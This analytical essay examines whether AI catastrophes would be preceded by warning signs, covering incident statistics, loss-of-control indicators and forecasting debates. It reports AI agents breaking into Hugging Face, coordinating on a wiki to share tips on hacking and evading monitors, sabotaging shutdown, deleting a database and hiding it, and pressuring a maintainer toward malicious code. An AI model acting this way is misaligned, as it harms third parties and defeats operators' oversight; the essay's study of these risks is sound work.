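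In these incidents, the models mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse than they otherwise would have. Researchers usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will recognise a test and behave better. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It is cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but acknowledges that three incidents in different settings cannot establish a trend.

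Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. Irregular was running that test too, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links Irregular to the OpenAI incident as well, although OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident started in its own internal test environment. At least the Anthropic and Meta cases are not fully independent evidence about AI models, because the way Irregular set up its tests may have contributed to both.

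Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective were also searching, and found that OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits there, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator of the wiki noticed the messages in June and began deleting them, and the agents responded by making backup pages. OpenAI employees visited the site after the activity ended, but the public learned of it only in September. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* later reported that agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised messages, but said this did not amount to hacking.

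Most of the incidents disclosed later were less serious. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had read public information on Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites in unexpected ways. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's agents had apparently tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. ABC News also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the website marked as spam.

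Most of these incidents came to light long after they happened, and seldom because an alarm had worked.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected it within days. |
| Claude's access to three organisations | From April | Anthropic searched its records in late July. |
| Messages on the German wiki | About two months, until around June | Outside researchers published their findings in September. |
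| Failed hacking attempts on Canada's national archives, by unidentified agents | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September. |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic had disclosed it by 10 October. |

### Why the incidents give no rate

This list is not enough to establish whether dangerous behaviour rose sharply, though it may have. Calculating a rate requires the number of incidents and the number of occasions on which one could have happened. For most of these cases, nobody outside the companies knows how many such occasions there were, and the number of incidents found depends on how hard people searched.

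The number of known incidents can rise because people search harder, even if nothing about the models has changed. If 50 incidents happen in spring and another 50 in autumn, and people discover 10% of them in spring and 60% in autumn, the number of known incidents rises from 5 to 30. The search for rogue agents intensified after July. According to Willison, the Nightingale researchers began looking because of the Hugging Face attack and asked an AI model to suggest kinds of websites that agents might be able to write to. NASA's foam records had a similar bias because cameras had filmed Columbia more fully than other shuttles.

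Voluntary disclosure makes comparisons between companies unreliable too. Anthropic searched its records and reported three incidents. A company that never searched would have none to report, so its silence is no evidence of how safe its models are. If the public holds each disclosure against the company that made it, other companies have a reason not to search.

Anthropic's search comes closest to giving a rate, because Anthropic states how many runs it covered. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But the 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic does not say how many had a live connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those would be about 1 in 167. Four of the six runs also involved the same scenario and company, so they are closer to one observation than to four. The runs were all hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so they are weak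 evidence about ordinary use.

The share of agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were less than 4% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, but 58% of those that used the message board. The first figure is more useful for judging how a typical agent behaves, and the second for judging what happens after agents find one another. The attack as a whole happened once, and neither percentage gives the chance of another like it next year.

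Incidents can prove that something is possible even when we don't know how many opportunities there were for them to occur. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that they did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. One case was enough to disprove the view that such an attack was impossible, but it was much weaker evidence for anyone who already expected one sooner or later.

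Researchers could also estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered by borrowing a method that biologists use to count animals. If one team finds 10 websites that agents have misused, another finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The teams have found 14 different sites between them, so about 6 remain. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. But they read each other's findings online, so it is probably too low, because teams that follow the same leads produce lists that overlap too much.

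A company could do better by checking a random sample of its agents' runs every month, all in the same way, whether or not anything had set off an alarm. OpenAI already did something similar when it replayed internal coding tasks to compare Astra with an older model. If it regularly published such figures, along with the number of runs and the method of checking, outsiders could tell whether misbehaviour had increased or the company had just searched more. A sample would probably still miss an event as rare as the Hugging Face attack, but it could show whether the smaller behaviours that led up to it, such as agents leaving notes for one another, were becoming more common.

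## Which signs could come before an AI catastrophe

A company that checks its agents' behaviour every month still has to decide what to look for. Intelligence analysts faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when they had to recognise preparations for an attack before it began. They listed what an enemy would probably do first, such as moving troops or building up equipment, and then watched for those signs. This method is called indications and warning.

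Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, apply the method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They use "loss of control" to mean a state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its limits that its operators can no longer stop it or undo what it does.

An indicator is a behaviour that would suggest danger if it occurred, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. Choosing the indicators first also helps analysts to avoid hindsight bias. After four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, two crisis simulations and a series of interviews, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues settled on seven indicators:

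- **Scheming.** A system secretly pursues a goal its operators do not want while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation.** It finds people who are easy to influence and exploits them.
- **Deception.** It systematically gives people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation.** It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition.** It obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond its limits.
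- **Goal misgeneralisation.** It learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right.
- **Drift.** It gradually loses its safe behaviour after release.

They also propose a scale of warning levels. At Level 1, signs appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 means widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrections no longer work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. It takes no position on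 the current level.

The scale may not give officials enough time to act, as its authors acknowledge. By Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use and acting faster than people can respond. But officials who act earlier, at Level 2, need to know how often safe systems would show the same signs.

### Two tests for false alarms

The first test concerns self-preservation. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave AI models tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. But a model might do this only because it is trying to finish its task and the instructions do not make clear whether allowing the shutdown takes priority.

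Suppose that with unclear instructions, a model that is only focused on its task sabotages shutdown 70% of the time, and one that resists shutdown for its own sake does so 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so seeing sabotage should raise the probability that a model resists shutdown for its own sake from, say, 5% to about 6%. If clear instructions reduce the sabotage rates to 2% and 50%, the ratio is 25, and sabotage should raise that probability from 5% to 57%. When Palisade told models plainly that shutdown took priority, some sabotaged it less often but did not stop. Those remaining cases are much stronger evidence of resistance for its own sake than the original 79 cases.

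Operators have a problem if they cannot turn a model off, even if it has no interest in surviving. The original result may therefore have been a real warning about control, even if it was misleading about the model's motives.

The second test concerns the rule that three indicators in one case point to Level 4. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, so the case fits most of the wording of Level 4. But they also call it isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2.

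All three labels describe much the same act of hiding a mistake. If each label has a likelihood ratio of 3 and an analyst treats them as independent, the combined ratio is 27, which raises a 5% belief in serious danger to 59%. If they are one piece of evidence, the belief should rise only to about 14%. Language models also make up facts when there is no mistake to hide, so some of the apparent concealment may have been ordinary error. The rule would work better if it counted separate acts instead of separate labels.

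### Searching public conversations

Both examples were found by people who happened to be looking. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to search more systematically in *Scheming in the wild*. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and commands that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. After scoring the evidence and removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour. None was catastrophic, but AI systems had ignored direct instructions, got around safeguards and lied to users.

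The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. If incidents had risen only as fast as discussion, the final monthly count would have been about a third as high. But the number of agents in use also matters. If it tripled, the rate of incidents per agent may hardly have changed after adjusting for the growth in discussion.

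A more basic limit of the method is that users post only what they notice. It would miss well-hidden scheming and anything that happens inside AI companies, so *we should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes monitoring developers' internal use as well as public use. The method's advantage is speed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that European rules give companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, whereas an emergency team might need to know within hours or minutes.

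### Four routes to catastrophe

The signs differ greatly between kinds of catastrophe. The lead times below are rough judgements, since none of these catastrophes has happened.

| Route | Signs that could appear | Who would see them | Innocent explanation | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems escape human control | Agents go online without permission, gather passwords or computing power, or falsify their records | Mainly the developer, sometimes cloud companies or website owners | A badly designed test, or an agent trying to finish its task | Weeks or months after clumsy early attempts, perhaps hours once a capable system gets out |
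| Large cyberattacks | AI finds serious flaws faster than defenders repair them, and agents carry out smaller attacks | AI developers, security companies, operators of power and water systems | Ordinary crime, or better detection | Months while a new ability spreads, minutes to days once an attack begins |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Models guide beginners through hard laboratory work, or someone places suspicious orders for genetic material | AI developers, DNA suppliers, police, health agencies | Students, legitimate research, a natural outbreak | Months or years after tests reveal the ability, possibly none after the first misuse |
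| Gradual transfer of decisions to AI | People overrule AI less often and forget how to do the work themselves | Staff, auditors and regulators, each with part of the picture | AI has improved, so fewer decisions need correcting | Years, but with no obvious last moment to act |

**Escape.** Useful warning signs can appear before an AI escapes. At OpenAI, agents began leaving one another notes two months before they broke into Hugging Face. The most informative signs are actions that do not help with the task. An agent that steals a password to finish its work may only be overeager, but that explanation is much weaker if the agent copies itself to an outside server after finishing.

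**Cyberattacks.** The number of reported attacks is a poor sign, because it also rises when defenders detect more of them. A better sign is how quickly attackers exploit newly discovered flaws compared with how quickly software owners repair them. If AI cuts the time to exploit a flaw from a month to a day and repairs still take two weeks, the danger has grown even if nobody has yet attacked anything important. AI developers' own tests should give the earliest warning, because they can reveal a new hacking ability before attackers have it.

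Early signs of a biological attack are hard to interpret because a student and a terrorist may ask an AI the same question. An order for the genetic material of a dangerous virus is a clearer sign, especially if the customer has no laboratory. Once people fall ill, doctors may at first mistake the attack for a natural outbreak, and investigators may never discover whether AI helped.

**Gradual transfer of control.** Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes a future in which people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, such as reported crime instead of actual crime. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* quotes his warning that there may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. But an organisation can test whether its staff still check an AI system's decisions. If they overruled the system in 10% of cases last year and 2%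 this year, either the system improved or people stopped checking. To find out which, managers could slip 100 known errors into old cases and ask staff to review them. If the staff catch 90, they are still paying attention, but if they catch 20, they have probably given up control already.

### Clumsy systems get caught

AI systems that can attempt something dangerous will probably exist before systems that can do it well, in which case the first attempts should fail publicly. Events in 2026 offer some support for this. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model that researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The UK's AI Security Institute declared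 a security incident.

The argument assumes that several systems make separate mistakes. Suppose ten independently built systems have dangerous aims, and each has a 20% chance of acting too early and getting caught. The chance that people catch at least one is then 89%. But if all ten are copies of one model, they may share its judgement, and the chance could be close to 20%.

People also have to recognise an AI's escape attempt when they catch one. An AI using a false name and malicious code looks like a human criminal. Even if developers identify the attempt correctly, they may fix only the route it used without asking what the system would do with better skills. Clumsy escape attempts are likely, but they are useful as warnings only if investigators pursue the causes.

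### Slow adoption leaves time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect warning. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new AI method has little effect until it becomes a product and organisations then change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit substantially from electricity because owners first had to redesign them around production lines.

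"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a system has to prove reliable in less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. In its example, developers would redesign a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. The paper treats deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on by using other AI systems and by examining a model's internal workings.

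Their own evidence is less reassuring about this order of events. They describe a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would not be known in time for a useful prediction. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The fault came out after the tool had passed its early tests and was in use where it could do serious harm.

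The argument also requires that harm come through adoption, which is false for some routes. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, and say that adversaries can match the leading models within months. To counter misuse, they propose resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that an attack does less damage. That may be good policy, but it does not ensure that small attacks will come before large ones. Slow adoption also does not help with an escape from a developer's own test, since no customer had adopted the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

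The argument from slow adoption is most convincing for the gradual transfer of decisions to AI, which regulators can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call the rate of adoption a key metric and admit that regulators could act too late if adoption became very fast. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions matter because the broader thesis is hard to refute with any single event. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the core of the thesis as a view of how AI and society affect each other, not any specific impact.

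### Capable systems may conceal

A system capable enough to cause a catastrophe might also be capable enough to hide its intentions. This argument holds only if the system has a harmful aim, can tell when people are watching, and is willing to wait.

The second premise has the most evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test. In other experiments, researchers trained models to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. This behaviour survived safety training, and the models sometimes learned from that training to recognise tests and conceal it better. These experiments show that training can fail to remove a harmful aim, but they provide little evidence about how often such aims arise naturally, because the researchers had trained the behaviour in.

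An AI system with hidden aims may also lose its chance to act on them if it waits, because developers replace models often. This gives some systems a reason to act early, and so reveal their aims, unless they expect their successors to share those aims.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that developers may help to hide the signs. He compares them to a manager who pays programmers to reduce error messages. The programmers fix some errors, but they also stop the software from reporting others. Developers do something similar when they train an AI system to repeat behaviour that people rate highly. In one experiment, a simulated hand trained this way learned to move in front of a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

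A commenter replied that such training both fixes faults and hides them, and could still do more good than harm. The objection is fair, and Wentworth's analogy cannot settle it. Developers would have to check for remaining faults with a method they had not used in training. For example, if they train a model until human raters see no deception, they should look for deception in its internal activity or in secretly monitored tasks.

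### Thresholds and single attacks

Some failures may appear only after an AI system passes a certain level of ability. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. The piece is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a halt to superintelligence.

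An AI takeover could become likely quite suddenly even if each ability it requires improves much less dramatically. Suppose that taking over requires five steps, and a system has a 50% chance of success at each. It would succeed overall about 3% of the time. If its chance at each step rose to 90%, the overall figure would be 59%. But evaluators can measure the five abilities separately before any damage happens, as nuclear analysts do with the safeguards in a reactor.

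Separate measurement fails when nobody knows which ability matters. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb, and people share the plans before someone discovers that it easily can. He also cites leaded petrol, whose effects on whole populations took decades to appear. This example is weaker because people went ahead despite early signs of danger. Several refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors warned about the fuel soon afterwards.

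The fusion example also shows how a single misuse could be the first sign. A biological attacker needs only one success, and experts may try before beginners do. Still, attackers often fail at first. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. The bacteria were a harmless vaccine strain, and neighbours complained only of the smell. This near miss came almost two years before the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but investigators did not work out what had happened until after the subway attack.

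### The insurer's small fires

Repairing visible faults can remove warnings without removing the worst danger. In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth imagines a fire insurer that earns $2.5 million a month. It pays claims of around $5 million once a year and $25 million once a decade, and in general N million dollars about every N^1.5 months. After each large fire, the company finds a way to prevent that kind of fire. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires, but not the rarest and largest, which have different causes. Wentworth says the company's expected loss was infinite at the start and still is, and that it now gets fewer warnings.

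The figures do not quite support this. If they mean that claims reach at least N million dollars once every N^1.5 months, claims average $3 million a month, so the company loses money, but its expected loss is finite. Claims above $25 million account for only $0.6 million of that average, so the company would be comfortably profitable if it prevented all smaller claims.

Wentworth's conclusion holds only if the tail is heavier. If claims of at least N million came every N^0.5 months, the average claim would be infinite, and preventing the smaller fires would hardly help. Deaths in wars between states follow a curve close to this one. Whether repairs reduce the total danger therefore depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured for AI.

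One commenter objected that an insurer's losses are limited to the buildings it covers. Wentworth accepts this for insurance but replies that a risk to human survival is an exception, where the size of a single event does matter. Another commenter asked why preventing small fires would remove any warning of a supervolcano, when small fires never gave one. Repairs remove useful warnings only if small and large failures have something in common, and in that case the repairs may prevent some of the large ones too.

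Wentworth's better argument is that a machine can have too many different faults for engineers to fix one at a time. If it has 100 parts and any six can interact to cause a failure, there are about 1.2 billion possible groups of six. A commenter answered that driverless cars usually fail for simpler reasons, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it. Wentworth thought this only meant that engineers had not yet reached the rare failures. For AI, the July break-in fits Wentworth's view, since the agents got around OpenAI's repairs.

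### Warnings that nobody is ready to use

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a true superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system. They think people could draw the wrong lesson even from a clear disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say that the world needed more powerful AI to defend itself.

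They also argue that people can learn from a failure only if they nearly understand what they are doing. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. OpenAI did somewhat better when it found that training had sometimes rewarded its agents for probing their surroundings, but that explanation is still far less specific than the one NASA's engineers found.

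Covid-19 is another possible example of a warning that governments failed to act on. Some experts had warned that laboratories might release a dangerous virus, and governments still did not ban the riskiest experiments after the pandemic. But nobody has established whether a laboratory released the virus, so this is weak evidence that people would ignore a clear warning. South Korea had five years between MERS and Covid-19 to apply what it had learned. An AI warning might leave much less time, which is the best reason to draft the response beforehand.

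These arguments conflict less than they seem to because they apply to different routes to catastrophe. Clumsy escape attempts by an AI could plausibly warn of a successful one, and slow adoption gives people time to notice that decisions are gradually passing to AI systems. Neither would protect much against a first biological attack. A year without a catastrophe would not settle the disagreement, but other observations could.

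| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy systems get caught | Monitors catch poorly planned attempts by models from several companies | Investigators find a skilled escape with no failed attempts before it |
| Slow adoption leaves time | Long trials in hospitals and utilities reveal serious faults before wide use | Organisations hand over critical decisions within months |
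| Capable systems conceal | Models behave much worse when they think nobody is watching | Secret and open checks keep giving the same results as models improve |
| Danger appears only past a threshold | Serious harm arrives without any change in the abilities that evaluators measure | Those measurements predict the harm in advance |
| A single misuse comes first | An attack succeeds, and a thorough search finds no earlier attempts | Police and companies stop several amateur attempts |
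| Repairs remove only small failures | Minor failures become rarer while serious ones continue at the same rate | Both become rarer together |
| Warnings go to waste | The same problem returns in a new form because nobody found its cause | Investigators find the cause, and governments use plans they had ready |

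## Whether new evidence changed minds and rules

An observation can settle an argument only if the people arguing accept it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, asked people on both sides of the AI debate to say in advance what would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other well-informed researchers, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The median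 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4.

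Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Part of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of very bad outcomes, the concerned group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The groups also differed in how far they trusted a long theoretical argument without a real example behind it, and the sceptics wanted the kind of evidence that waiting is supposed to supply.

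### Which events would move them

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's estimates. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. To compare the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each one's value of information, which is how far the answer should be expected to move a person's estimate. If U is the catastrophe and C the earlier event, it equals

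P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

where D measures how far a probability has moved from b to a:

D(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

In one example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty, which is roughly as much as the concerned group's best questions would remove.

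The table gives median answers for seven of the events.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
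| The median superforecaster's risk estimate reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 23% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

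For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes sides has probably seen something important. But we can't tell from this what would persuade the colleague.

The answers about the two disasters are odd, because the concerned group would become less worried if AI killed many thousands of people. Some may have expected such a shock to bring a strong response from governments. But participants gave these answers after about an hour's thought. When they had earlier spent ten minutes on almost the same question, the concerned group's median rose to 37%. Each group had only 11 people, so single figures like these are unreliable.

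### Why the gap hardly closed

The METR question narrowed the disagreement most, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, who start 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the sceptic's estimate would barely change and the concerned participant's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR found nothing, the gap would shrink to about 19. Combining the pair's views gives a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculate an expected gap of 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than the original. The rounded figures they print give closer to 21.7, but the expected reduction is only about one point either way.

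That small gain comes from the years in which nothing is found. The concerned participant relaxes a little, and the sceptic stays put.

The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much evidence they can expect to see. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. A sceptic who promises to wait for strong evidence before acting should therefore expect never to see it, so even a sincere promise does not predict action.

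These results still leave room for evidence to change minds. For the median sceptic, a rise from 0.1% to 1% implies a likelihood ratio of about 10, and a second, independent finding of the same strength would raise the estimate to about 9%. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how several surprises together would change the estimates, so the 5% is not an upper limit on how far the groups could converge. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," which suggests that the groups might agree on rules without agreeing on the probability.

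### Trees of questions

FRI had also been using another method to look for better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build a simplified network of events that lead to or away from a catastrophe. An expert starts with the final question and names an earlier event that would greatly change the probability of the catastrophe. One branch assumes that the event happens and the other that it doesn't, and the expert then looks for the next informative event on each.

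Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that a developer will shut down an AI system for seeking power. The expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if that happens and 3% if it does not, which makes 4.4% overall. On the shutdown branch, the next question might be whether governments respond well. If the expert thinks this 60% likely, the 10% could split into 4% with a good response and 19% with a poor one. The tree shows that a shutdown can be reassuring or alarming depending on what follows, which single questions do not show.

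Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a series on a public forecasting site. According to the series, 21 AI experts and a group of skilled forecasters took part in the project between May 2022 and October 2023. The final question is whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Four earlier events serve as indicators. Two have deadlines in 2030: AI takes over administrative power from people, and revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, keeps doubling every two years. The other two have deadlines in 2050: a developer shuts down an AI system for seeking power, and an AI catastrophe occurs and gets an inadequate response. None of the deadlines has passed.

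### What has happened to the questions

Of the adversarial collaboration's questions, the one about mathematics has the clearest answer so far. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which was on the question's list, in 88 hours in September 2026. The concerned group had put the chance of such a result by 2030 at 10%, and the sceptics had put it at 20%.

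Participants in FRI's earlier tournament, in 2022, also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025.

Yet the table shows that both groups expected to learn almost nothing about the risk of catastrophe from a mathematical breakthrough. If they meant it, the most spectacular evidence of the past three years should not have changed their minds. This is hard for the sceptics to defend, because one of their main arguments was that 2100 is too soon for AI to become that dangerous, and a breakthrough that arrives years early weakens that argument. They had only ten minutes for the question, and may have considered whether the breakthrough would happen but not what an early date would imply.

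Another question may remain unsettled even after a relevant event occurs. The question is whether a developer will try "to disable or destroy" an expensive AI system after it seeks power, and qualifying behaviour includes hacking and getting around limits set by the developer. Careful judges could disagree about whether OpenAI's temporary pause after its persistent agent escaped the sandbox counts. If it does, the concerned group's estimate should be 30% instead of 18%.

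The METR question has a similar weakness. The groups might agree on the facts and still dispute the answer, because "successfully evade being deactivated" could mean renting servers from several cloud companies and restarting any lost copy, or holding out inside a secured data centre, which is much harder. The July attack would not be enough for a yes, because the question requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can do all three things, and a large share of the agents stopped when something shut them down.

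### One policy of waiting

Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, publicly recommended waiting and later announced that the wait was over. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that there was a decent chance that much stronger government action would eventually be warranted, but that this would depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules that could work. Until then, he wanted limited rules.

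His requests grew quickly over the rest of the year.

| 2026 | Main new evidence | What the evidence was about | What Amodei asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved able to threaten computer security | Capability | Compulsory tests, and a government power to block a model's release |
| September | AI was speeding up AI research, and agents had attacked Hugging Face | Speed of progress, and misbehaviour | Slower development, with outside evaluators inside companies |
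| November | AI was passing human ability in field after field | Capability | A law that includes speed limits on AI improving AI |

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were "clearly here". He proposed treating advanced models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test them for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed.

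Only one of these dangers clearly met the conditions he had set in January. He was forecasting when he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. The proposal can still be defended, because a compulsory test would help gather the missing evidence, and the power to block a model would depend on the result.

By September, Amodei wanted the whole field to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His essay links to an open letter of 28 July with a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier".

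None of this evidence measured the probability of a catastrophe. Amodei extrapolated from misbehaviour that had occurred, expecting models to gain new abilities and assuming that they would still behave about as badly. That assumption matters most. If the agents attacked because their tasks were impossible and their sandbox was insecure, developers may fix those problems before models gain the new abilities. But more capable models could behave worse if training rewards such behaviour, as OpenAI found in at least one run. It is reasonable to plan for the second possibility, although the attack alone doesn't show which is right.

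Outsiders also cannot check whether Amodei applied his January test consistently, because he never listed the observations that would pass it. In June he wrote that safety advocates had long suspected where AI was going, but asked for transparency laws because these "felt like all that was possible". So the new evidence may have changed what he thought others would accept more than what he believed.

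On some points, Amodei's views did not change. He still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In November, he again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

### Who should set the pace

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A shorter version, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. This is fair evidence about the company's incentives, but not about whether the danger is real.

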